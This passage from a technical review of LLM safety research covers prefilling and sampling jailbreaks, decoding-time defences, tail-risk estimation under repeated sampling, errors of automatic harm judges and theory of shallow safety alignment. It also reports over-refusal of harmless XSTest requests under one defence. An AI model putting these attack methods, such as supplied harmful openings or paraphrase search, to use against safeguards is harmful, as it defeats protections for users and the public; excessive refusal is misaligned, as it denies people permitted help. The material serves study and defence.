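The weight $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows when the full context keeps many more tokens than the answer alone. Liu and colleagues call the second set of logits a self-evaluation, but the calculation mainly removes the jailbreak prompt from the context and contains no explicit judgement of harm.

The method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 75.5 to 92.5 per cent under one automated prompt attack and from 43.5 to 79.5 per cent under a second. It took only about 4 per cent longer per token. The gain was smaller for Gemma-1.1-7B under the second attack, from 22 to 34 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests mostly stayed rare, though on one set they rose from 2 to 8 per cent for Guanaco-7B. Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that work through the prompt. The benefit might not carry over to prefilling, because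 the opening supplied by the attacker would remain in both calculations.

The defence in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) adjusts only the first 30 tokens of an answer. It is designed to preserve refusals at high temperatures without changing the variety of other answers. The paper also describes an earlier defence, SafeDecoding, which moves the first few token choices towards those of a second, safety-tuned model. Both defences reinforce the beginning of the answer, where ordinary safety tuning is already strongest.

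Bach and colleagues' penalty on base-favoured tokens applies throughout the answer instead. It changes the logit of each such token $v$ to

$$u'(v) = u_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \alpha\,\big(u_{\text{base}}(v) - u_{\text{tuned}}(v)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. Scores on seven of nine general tests changed by less than a point. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The method needs the base model running alongside the tuned one, which makes it expensive.

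The combination of the two models still assigns probabilities to text through softmax, yet the supplied four-token openings almost never worked on it. Softmax alone therefore cannot explain why prefilling succeeds so often on ordinary tuned models. However, four tokens are a mild test, and the experiment did not include attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

Zhang and colleagues restored refusals without a second model. At intervals during an answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, let the model write up to 20 tokens, and stopped the answer if these contained a refusal. On most well-tuned models, this raised the refusal rate above 95 per cent for every length of supplied harmful text they tested. For Claude Sonnet 4, it did so even after 500 tokens of such text. The harmful text was still in the context, and the main change was that a new turn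 seemed to begin. This suggests that these models can still refuse late in an answer, but that ordinary tuning has tied refusal to the start of a turn.

Reinserting the marker may also make models too cautious. Zhang and colleagues report little needless refusal for their approach as a whole. But when Yang and colleagues tested the version that reinserts the marker, models refused 38 to 48 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones. The unmodified models refused 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the restored refusals may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse at the marker, as well as any recognition that the text is harmful.

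Yang and colleagues' own defence adjusts the model's hidden states while the model processes the supplied opening and continues the answer. The adjustment is meant to keep the internal signal associated with refusal near its level before the opening. On the three models in the table above, attack success rates fell to at most 3.8 per cent with short openings and 2.5 per cent with 500-token ones, while refusals on XSTest stayed between 6.4 and 16.0 per cent. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 11.5 per cent of the long openings still worked on one test set.

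As a control, the researchers made similar adjustments in random directions. On Llama-3.1, 49.5 per cent of the short openings still succeeded, so the choice of direction mattered. On Gemma 4, however, random adjustments cut the success rate to 0.3 per cent, almost as low as with the real defence. A defence can evidently stop harmful answers on some models without acting on anything specific to refusal.

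### Training a model to deflect

None of these defences helps much if the attacker can keep suppressing refusals. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to deflect instead of refusing. A deflecting model appears to comply but answers a harmless question on the same topic. For example, when someone asks how to rob a museum, it describes how museums protect their collections.

This might work because of the training data. The researchers built 3,400 preference pairs from 100 harmful instructions, and both answers in each pair began with the same agreeable phrase. The model could therefore learn which answer was better only from what followed that phrase. In ordinary refusal data, by contrast, the first few words usually distinguish the two answers.

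The logit-level attack's success rate fell from 92.6 to 34.9 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 89.3 to 8.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 94.7 to 13.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The trained models still refused most plain harmful requests, although the Llama-3.2 model's refusal rate fell from 95.8 to 85.6 per cent. The evidence is limited to one attack of this type, whose supplied opening resembled those in the training data.

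Rachidy and colleagues also compared two training objectives on the same data. Direct preference optimisation left the Llama-3.2 model with a success rate of 72.6 per cent, against 8.5 for contrastive preference optimisation, the method they had chosen. The second method drops the reference model and adds an imitation loss on the preferred answer:

$$L = L_{\text{prefer}} + \lambda L_{\text{NLL}}$$

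Here $L_{\text{prefer}}$ rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the next-token loss on the preferred answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The large difference gives some support to the claim about objectives, since the examples were identical. But it comes from one small model and one training configuration. The two objectives also differ in two ways, so the improvement may come from the imitation term or from dropping the reference model. It may also come from settings that happened to suit one method better.

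### Attackers who already hold the parameters

A practical objection to all these experiments is that anyone with full control over decoding usually has the model's parameters as well, and could remove the refusals by retraining. This can take little effort, since a few updates were enough to undo Llama-2-7B-Chat's tuning. The same person could also switch off any defence that runs during decoding.

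Struppek and colleagues' results partly support the objection. The researchers tested versions of three models whose safeguards other people had removed by editing the parameters. With five plain attempts per request, these versions gave harmful answers to 78.2 per cent of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6 for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Prefilling achieved roughly the same rates when success with any of the 115 openings counted. In paired comparisons, a language model judged the edited versions' answers clearer and more complete for both Qwen models, but chose the prefilled answers for GPT-OSS in 86.9 per cent of cases. For someone who has the parameters, then, interfering with decoding is more a convenience than a new capability. It matters more on hosted services that let users supply an opening or read probabilities, though providers can restrict both.

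Decoding experiments have an advantage over retraining as evidence about the cause of jailbreaks. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so a later harmful answer could depend partly on what the model learned from the new examples. Prefilling and new sampling settings leave the parameters unchanged. If the model then completes a harmful answer, it already had the ability to do so, and its refusal must have depended on something the intervention changed.

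*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) traced the weak point to a stretch of the answer longer than the first token but shorter than the whole. Strengthening the model's internal signal of harm in the first half of a prefilled answer partly restored refusals, while the same amount of intervention in the second half had almost no effect. In another test, blocking the early part of the answer from drawing on the supplied opening raised refusals by 21 percentage points. The study found no single internal component that selectively controlled refusal.

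This fits with Zhang and colleagues' success at much greater depths, because their inserted marker creates a new beginning. It also qualifies the claim that such experiments show where refusal is stored. The experiments locate the positions in the text where the model settles on refusing or complying, but the parameters responsible may be spread widely. The base model in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* showed the same collapse after a supplied opening, which suggests that the tendency to continue the opening comes largely from pretraining and that safety tuning failed to counteract it.

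## What repeated sampling reveals about rare harmful answers

In most of the decoding experiments, someone made a harmful answer more likely by changing the settings or the opening of the answer. A tuned model can also give a harmful answer by chance without such changes, because it usually draws its tokens at random. This rarely happens on a single request, but it might happen to someone who asks thousands of times, and a service with millions of users faces a similar risk every day. Researchers call the danger from such individually unlikely answers tail risk.

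### Ten thousand answers to each request

The largest direct measurement comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without adding any jailbreaks. For each request, they sampled 10,000 answers from each of five safety-tuned open models at a temperature of 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, the researchers also generated one answer per request by always taking the most probable token.

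| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The right-hand column counts requests, not answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about 232 of the 313 requests at some point, but for many of them it may have refused more than 9,990 times out of 10,000. If each answer to a request has the same probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among $n$ is

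$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each answer to a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is 63 per cent when $p$ is 0.0001 and 1 per cent when $p$ is 0.000001. The experiment therefore detects probabilities down to roughly one in ten thousand and mostly misses smaller ones. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to about 82 per cent of the requests. A request with a $p$ of 0.0003 would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no harmful answers in 10,000, so $p$ is probably lower than that for most of these requests. It could be just below 0.0003 or many orders of magnitude smaller.

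A probability this small can matter to a large service even if it is of little use to an individual attacker. If a service received a million harmful requests a day and each had a $p$ of 0.000001, it would give one harmful answer a day on average. An individual attacker would have to send the same request thousands of times and then find the one useful reply, and the provider might well notice the repeated requests.

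Small samples can miss rare harmful answers. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, concluded that about three answers per request reveal most of the observable harm, because their success rates grew little after that. But they drew at most five answers per request, mainly from very small models, and labelled them with simple rules. If each answer has a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful, five answers have only about a 0.05 per cent chance of including a harmful one. Success rates would therefore also level off between three and five answers if the remaining harmful answers were rare.

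### Estimating rare events with fewer samples

Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model whose tendency to refuse they had weakened, and then corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

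Here $x$ is the request, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the answers from the altered copy, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls an answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction reduces the weight of answers that the alteration made more likely. Suppose the alteration makes each harmful answer 2,000 times more likely, raising their total probability from 0.0001 in the original model to 0.2 in the altered copy. Of 500 answers from the altered copy, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate will be about 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

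The method works well only if the altered copy stays close to the original, because otherwise a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the two models and chose the blend that kept the estimates most stable. With 1,000 answers per request, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Estimates far below 0.0001 are harder to trust, since 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check them.

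Because this method takes less computation, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to deceive. The probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was 0.00000013 for the original wording and 0.28 for the most harmful paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after far fewer samples. Safety tuning evidently suppresses harmful answers to some wordings far more than to others with nearly the same meaning, so an attacker would usually do better to rephrase a request than to repeat it.

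Some wordings are much more likely to produce harm than the average, so Angell and colleagues also tried to forecast the worst case. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests have a probability of harm no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $m$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^m$. They estimated $F$ from 30 per cent of the paraphrases, and the forecasts matched the other 70 per cent well. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put paraphrases of the same requests on both sides, while real users might send requests unlike any in the sample.

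### What the differences between models imply

All five models use softmax, which gives every harmful answer some probability, so softmax cannot explain why the share of requests with a harmful answer ranged from 17.9 to 99.5 per cent. Safety tuning is an obvious candidate, but the table does not isolate its effect because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and developer.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) comes closer by comparing a tuned model with its own base version. The experiment added random noise to the model's internal representation of each request, which requires access to the model itself, and counted how often the answer was harmful. By the fitted figures, a typical request drew a harmful answer on about 49 per cent of tries with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and about 1.2 per cent with the tuned version, at the same noise level. These rates are rough because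 the judge made many errors, but tuning seems to have cut the probability by a factor of about 40 without changing how the model turns logits into probabilities. The probability claim explains why the chance of a harmful answer is above zero, but it does not explain a difference of this size.

The results fit the objective claim better, though they do not establish it. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a model at the optimum of the safety objective still complied with a probability of about 0.00005. Over 10,000 answers, that gives more than a one in three chance of at least one compliant answer. A model could therefore optimise the usual objective perfectly and still fail this test. But insufficient training would also leave some harmful answers, and we cannot tell from the table which cause is responsible.

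Measured safety also depends on which rare answers the decoder can produce. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested whether any sufficiently likely harmful answer exists for a request, rather than how often one appears. They found one for 24 per cent of 128 requests under Llama 3.1 8B's default settings, which use top-p sampling, and for over 90 per cent with top-k sampling. When a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.99, top-p allows only that token, while top-k still allows others. For 30 requests, they found a harmful answer only under alternative settings, which agrees with the earlier experiments on deliberate changes to sampling. Many searches ran out of time, so the 24 per cent figure is a minimum.

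Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's hidden states and train it to behave safely anyway. They found no harmful answers under its default settings, and harmful answers to only 2.3 per cent of requests with top-k sampling. The search was limited to ten minutes per request and may have missed others, but this training left the model with far fewer harmful answers that such a search could find.

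### How success grows with the number of attempts

For a single request, the formula above gives the whole curve. A test set mixes easy requests with hard ones, and its attack success rate after $N$ attempts per request is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_p\big[(1-p)^N\big]$$

where the average runs over the requests, each with its own $p$. The easy requests succeed in the first few attempts, so later growth depends on how many requests have a very small $p$. Researchers disagreed in 2026 about the shape of that part of the curve. Most of the attempts in their experiments were slightly altered or rewritten copies of a request, not exact repeats.

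In January, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, proposed that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of successes per request then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, and for large $N$ the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks as a power law:

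$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model, the attack, the judge and the test set. A low $\alpha$ means that many requests have a tiny $p$, so the remaining share falls slowly as attempts increase. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the remaining share to a tenth of its previous value.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for a single request, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because a request with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated $p$ of zero, so it is predicted never to succeed. The experiments also show that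 a one-try success rate can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started out less successful than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

In September, Biroli rejected the fixed power law. In the alternative model, the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a normal distribution across requests. Extremely small values of $p$ are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent rises slowly with more attempts. The measurements covered 400 requests with up to 10,000 attempts each. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the stricter of two judges, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. Doubling the number of attempts therefore removed about 9 per cent of the remaining requests at 30 attempts and about 36 per cent at 3,000.

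Biroli also fitted both models to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. Across two Qwen models and three ways of labelling harm, predictions of the remaining share were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 with Biroli's model and 1.25 to 1.94 with the Beta model.

Halder and colleagues had reported in March that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential decline in the remaining share. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once every request except the hardest has succeeded, the curve follows $(1-p)^N$ for that one request, which is exponential. As this explanation predicts, the change came later in larger random subsets of the test set.

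The dispute matters less for short-range forecasts. On the smaller Qwen model, the two approaches were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Biroli's approach has better support for longer forecasts, but mainly from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from noise added inside the model. Feng and colleagues altered the text instead. Neither approach can show that every request eventually succeeds, because both assume that $p$ is above zero for every request. The theorems on whether a jailbreak always exists make the same assumption.

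### Errors of automatic judges

Each model in Angell and colleagues' experiment gave 3.1 million answers, too many for people to read, so studies of this kind depend on automatic judges. Repeated sampling magnifies the judges' false alarms in the same way as real successes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers would count 63 per cent of requests as successful jailbreaks after 100 answers each, even if every answer were harmless.

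Published error rates are often higher than that. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the unsuccessful answers in one dataset and 3.9 per cent in the other. More than a third of the answers that one widely used judge flagged in the second dataset were not harmful according to the human labels. However, that dataset leaves out refusals. Judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for help, so the rates would be much lower for a model that nearly always refuses.

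Strong models are inconsistent judges too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five leading models grade the same 6,840 attempts. One model rated 20.0 per cent of them harmful, while the other four rated between 58.3 and 66.5 per cent harmful.

The success rate measured under repeated sampling depends on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and collected 100 answers to each with the software's default settings. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 per cent, a trained classifier gave 80 per cent, and a language model with detailed grading instructions gave 50 per cent. Some apparent successes were incoherent text that only contained words from the request. When one of the researchers read the answers, about 42 per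 cent of the requests seemed to have at least one real success.

That check was informal and relied on one person's judgement. But with one answer per request, all three judges had put the same model at 0 per cent, so even the lowest estimate is a large increase. A tuned model will therefore sometimes answer a plain request it normally refuses, even by the strictest judge's count, though the estimated size of the effect varies by a factor of two or more depending on the judge.

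Biroli's human audit in September was more systematic, covering 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that were labelled without knowledge of the judges' verdicts. Only 14 per cent of the answers that the main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79 per cent of those that the stricter judge flagged and 88 per cent of those that both flagged.

These errors undermine the main judge's finding that all 400 requests produced a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts. When both judges had to agree, 39 requests never produced one. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 audited answers that the main judge alone had flagged were harmful, so its flags there were nearly all false alarms. The finding about the shape of the growth curve is more reliable. Biroli repeated the analysis with each judge's labels and with only the answers both had flagged, and the rising exponent fitted the data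 better than a fixed one every time.

Judges also miss harmful answers, so a measured rate can be too low as well as too high. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automatic judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the answers that people considered safe but missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed 33 per cent. Biroli's audit found 3 harmful answers among 96 that both judges had passed. If that share held for all 3.8 million such answers, the judges would have missed about 119,000, roughly four times as many harmful answers as they correctly flagged. However, three cases are far too few for a firm estimate, and the audit counted even partial or garbled help as harmful.

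No comparable audit covers the five models in Angell and colleagues' table, but its figures show that a uniform rate of false alarms cannot explain the gap between Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. If the judge wrongly flagged the same share of every model's answers, that share could be at most about 0.00002, because a higher one would have marked more than the observed 17.9 per cent of Olmo's requests even if Olmo never gave a harmful answer. The same share would mark only about 18 per cent of Llama's requests, far below the observed 74.0 per cent. Uneven errors could explain some of the gap if Llama more often writes vague or confused answers that are neither refusals nor real help. A few hundred human labels per model would show how much of the gap they explain.

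## Where the safety objective sends its learning signal

Comparisons of tuned models with their base models show that tuning mostly changes the start of the answer, but they do not explain why. Several researchers have looked for the reason in the training objectives. If an objective gives almost no learning signal after the first few tokens, more examples of the usual kind would help little, and the objective would be the cause of the weakness.

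### Openings that training rarely visits

Qi and colleagues explain the pattern informally by noting that ordinary safety tuning rarely trains a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers people wrote, and people do not naturally write an answer that starts to help with a crime and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to answers the model generates itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for how it continues one.

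Suppose a partly tuned model starts to comply in one of every thousand answers to harmful requests. Out of 10,000 sampled answers, it can then learn what to do after a compliant opening from only about ten. Such answers become rarer as the model gets better at refusing.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a case in which the same limit kept models from learning harmful behaviour. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit their reinforcement learning environment in harmful ways, while safety-tuned models of that size did so little or not at all. On-policy training can reinforce only what a model already generates, and the tuned models rarely generated the harmful behaviour. By the same logic, such training cannot correct a harmful continuation that the model never samples.

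Qi and colleagues note a connection to exploration in reinforcement learning but do not develop it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) measures the difficulty of exploration by comparing how often a situation arises in the behaviour of interest with how often training starts from it. Ordinary tuning starts every answer from the prompt, not from the harmful opening that prefilling supplies. *PC-PG* (2020) warns that the learning signal often vanishes when training covers situations poorly and rewards are sparse. If this explanation is right, developers could restore the signal by starting some training answers from points other than the prompt.

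### Expected harm after each token

A much stronger claim comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Young argues that shallow safety alignment is the optimal result of standard objectives, so that neither better optimisation nor more data can remove it. The analysis takes one prompt and assumes a function that gives every complete answer $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

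$$H(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{base}}$ is the base model and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the weight on harm. This is the safety objective in a different notation. The reward is minus the harm score, the base model serves as the reference, and $\lambda$ equals $1/\beta$.

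The derivation follows the expected harm as the answer grows:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

The average runs over all the ways the model might finish the answer after its first $t$ tokens. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the average harm of all answers to the prompt. After the last one, $h_T$ is the harm of the actual answer. Each token changes the forecast by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and these changes add up:

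$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

Before the model draws token $t$, the average of $\Delta_t$ is zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already averages over every token that might come next. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

Training needs the gradient of expected harm, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest, so that it can move the other way. A standard identity gives

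$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Harm}(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction that makes the chosen token more likely. Its average over the possible tokens at a position is also zero, because their probabilities must sum to one.

Substituting the sum of changes for the harm score produces a product $\Delta_j\, g_t$ for every pair of positions. If $j$ comes before $t$, the model already knows $\Delta_j$ when it draws token $t$, and $g_t$ averages to zero. If $j$ comes after $t$, then $g_t$ is already known and $\Delta_j$ averages to zero. Only the products with $j = t$ survive, which leaves

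$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\text{Cov}(h_t,\, g_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

Because the covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, a position contributes to the gradient only if different tokens there lead to different expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score, later tokens cannot change the expected harm, so every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon.

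A graded version applies to answers whose harm is nearly settled. Young defines the harm information $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, the average squared change in the forecast at position $t$, and proves that the gradient from that position is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. If $\lambda$ is small and each position has its own parameters, the average divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$.

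These are averages over many answers, and single updates look different. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty is spread over its tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that this one reward influences the update for every token, which makes training noisy. The probability of a late token that made no difference to the harm still rises or falls with the rest of the answer, and these changes cancel only over many samples. Updates beyond the horizon, where the average gradient is zero, therefore have no consistent direction but can still cause some random drift.

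### A two-token answer

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the second is one of two equally likely closing words. The model complies with probability 0.2, and the harm score is 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. The forecast of the harm score starts at 0.2, moves to 1 or 0 after the first token, and doesn't change after the second.

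The model's choice at the first position depends on the difference between the logits for compliance and refusal. Increasing this difference slightly raises the log-probability of compliance at a rate of 0.8 and lowers that of refusal at a rate of 0.2, so the first position contributes $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0 \times (-0.2) = 0.16$. At the second position the rates are 0.5 and −0.5. Both closing words have a harm of 1 after a compliant opening, so the second position contributes $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 \times (-0.5) = 0$. Training therefore reduces compliance at the first token but provides no signal to change the second.

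A small change to the example makes it more realistic. After a compliant opening, let the second token either continue the harmful answer, with a probability of 0.99, or turn back to a refusal, with a probability of 0.01. The harm score is now 1 only if the model complies and then continues. The same calculation gives these gradients:

| Training starts from | Probability of a compliant opening | Signal at the first token | Signal at the second token |
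|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| The prompt | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |
| The prompt | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 |
| A supplied compliant opening | 1 | none | 0.0099 |

The signal at the second token is weak partly because the model seldom reaches that token and partly because it nearly always continues when it does. Supplying the opening removes the first cause and makes the signal about a thousand times as strong as in the third row, although the harm score and the model's probability of turning back are the same.

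### Whether "settled" means "inherent"

Young's theorem holds when harm is settled, meaning that no continuation the model could produce would change the harm score. Real models do not easily meet this condition. As Young also notes, softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that has begun a harmful answer can still abandon it. If abandoning it would lower the harm score, the learning signal is weak but not zero.

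An experiment by Lyu and colleagues also suggests that the opening of an answer determines the rest less than it seems to. They controlled the text of the answer and inserted harmful material partway through a refusal. In more than 75 per cent of cases, the next 50 tokens from two chat models contained no refusal phrase. The absence of a refusal phrase is a loose measure of harm, but the result shows that a refusal opening makes a harmful answer improbable without ruling it out.

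A weak signal also affects the speed of training more than its endpoint. The exact solution of the safety objective multiplies the base probability of each answer by $\exp(-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y))$ and rescales. Among answers with a harmful opening, this raises the odds of turning back rather than continuing by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$, however long the opening is. If the base model turns back 1 per cent of the time, the optimal model turns back 60 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 5$ and 99.6 per cent at $\lambda = 10$. In this example, perfect optimisation of the standard objective would produce deep safety, contrary to Young's conclusion that the quality of optimisation makes no difference.

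Harmful openings are rare, which makes this optimum hard to reach. Training uses a finite number of samples, and all positions share the same parameters, so frequent situations can easily outweigh rare ones. Rarity does not change the optimum itself, because it weakens the pressure against harm and the KL penalty by the same factor.

Young's bound on the divergence is consistent with this because, like the KL penalty, it averages over the tuned model's own answers, where harmful openings are rare. Young presents the bound as an explanation of the early peak that Qi and colleagues measured, but they measured it on harmful answers that another model wrote.

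A reward model could still judge harm from an answer's opening alone. If it gives a bad score to any answer that opens with compliance, even one that then stops and refuses, nothing the language model writes later can change the score. The gradient after the opening is then zero, even if training starts there. Young acknowledges that a reward model may have a horizon of its own. Such a reward model is plausible, because Qi and colleagues concluded in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the early tokens of two answers are enough to judge which is better. The remedy would be to train the reward model on answers that change course midway.

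Starting training answers from different text seems to help when the reward is based on the final answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a reward but started some training answers from unsafe reasoning. When the test also supplied unsafe reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way gave safe answers 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent after the same reinforcement learning without the unsafe starting text.

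### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young's proposed remedy adds a term to the objective:

$$H_{\text{deep}}(\theta) = H(\theta) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$R$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that suggest a return to refusal. $Q$ is a distribution of harmful openings that come from a source other than the model. The positive number $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions. Because the openings come from $Q$, the model receives a learning signal even after text it would almost never write.

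Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal probability of a recovery token has a simple form. If the base model's probability is $p_0$, the new probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

The penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of turning back. Adding 5 raises a 1 per cent chance (log-odds of about −4.6) to 60 per cent (log-odds of about 0.4). The standard objective with $\lambda = 5$ produces the same shift at its optimum, but here training gets a direct signal at openings it would otherwise hardly ever reach.

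The shift's effect depends on the base model. If the chance of turning back is one in a million, a shift of 5 raises it only to about 0.015 per cent, and an even chance requires a shift of 13.8. In the 1 per cent example, the shift also produces a KL divergence of about 2.1 at that position, more than five times that of the earlier example, in which the probability of a refusal rose from 0.5 to 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, the model may diverge this much at every position, which Young describes as a trade-off between depth and preserving other abilities. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a shift of 5 at the first token shrinks to 0.4 by the fiftieth, where it raises a 1 per cent chance to only 1.5 per cent.

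The formula also simplifies the balance between the two terms. The recovery term averages over $Q$, while the KL penalty averages over the model's own answers. If an opening is 100 times as common in $Q$ as in those answers, Young's more careful calculation multiplies the shift by 100, and the KL penalty hardly restrains the change.

A model can write a recovery token such as "Sorry" and still go on to help. Young offers no experiments, and the guarantee assumes that training can set the probabilities after each opening independently, but a real model has to fit them all with one set of parameters.

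Young presents the remedy as a change of objective rather than more data, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Qi and colleagues pursued much the same aim by adding examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening and training on them with the ordinary imitation loss. Their dataset thus supplies the distribution $Q$ that Young's formula includes in the objective. Evidence that models need this kind of signal therefore does not by itself favour the claim about objectives over the claim about data and effort.

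### A base model that already knows how to continue

Lyu and colleagues derive the early concentration from what the base model learned in pretraining. They define autoregressive consistency as a tendency to continue whatever has begun. Formally, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every actual next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, for an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

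Tokens that the model already predicts confidently produce little learning signal. If the model gives the actual next token a probability $p$, the derivative of the next-token loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$, which is −0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 and −0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. During supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the base model gives the first words low probability, so they produce a strong signal. The rest of the refusal is easy to predict from those words, so it produces very little.

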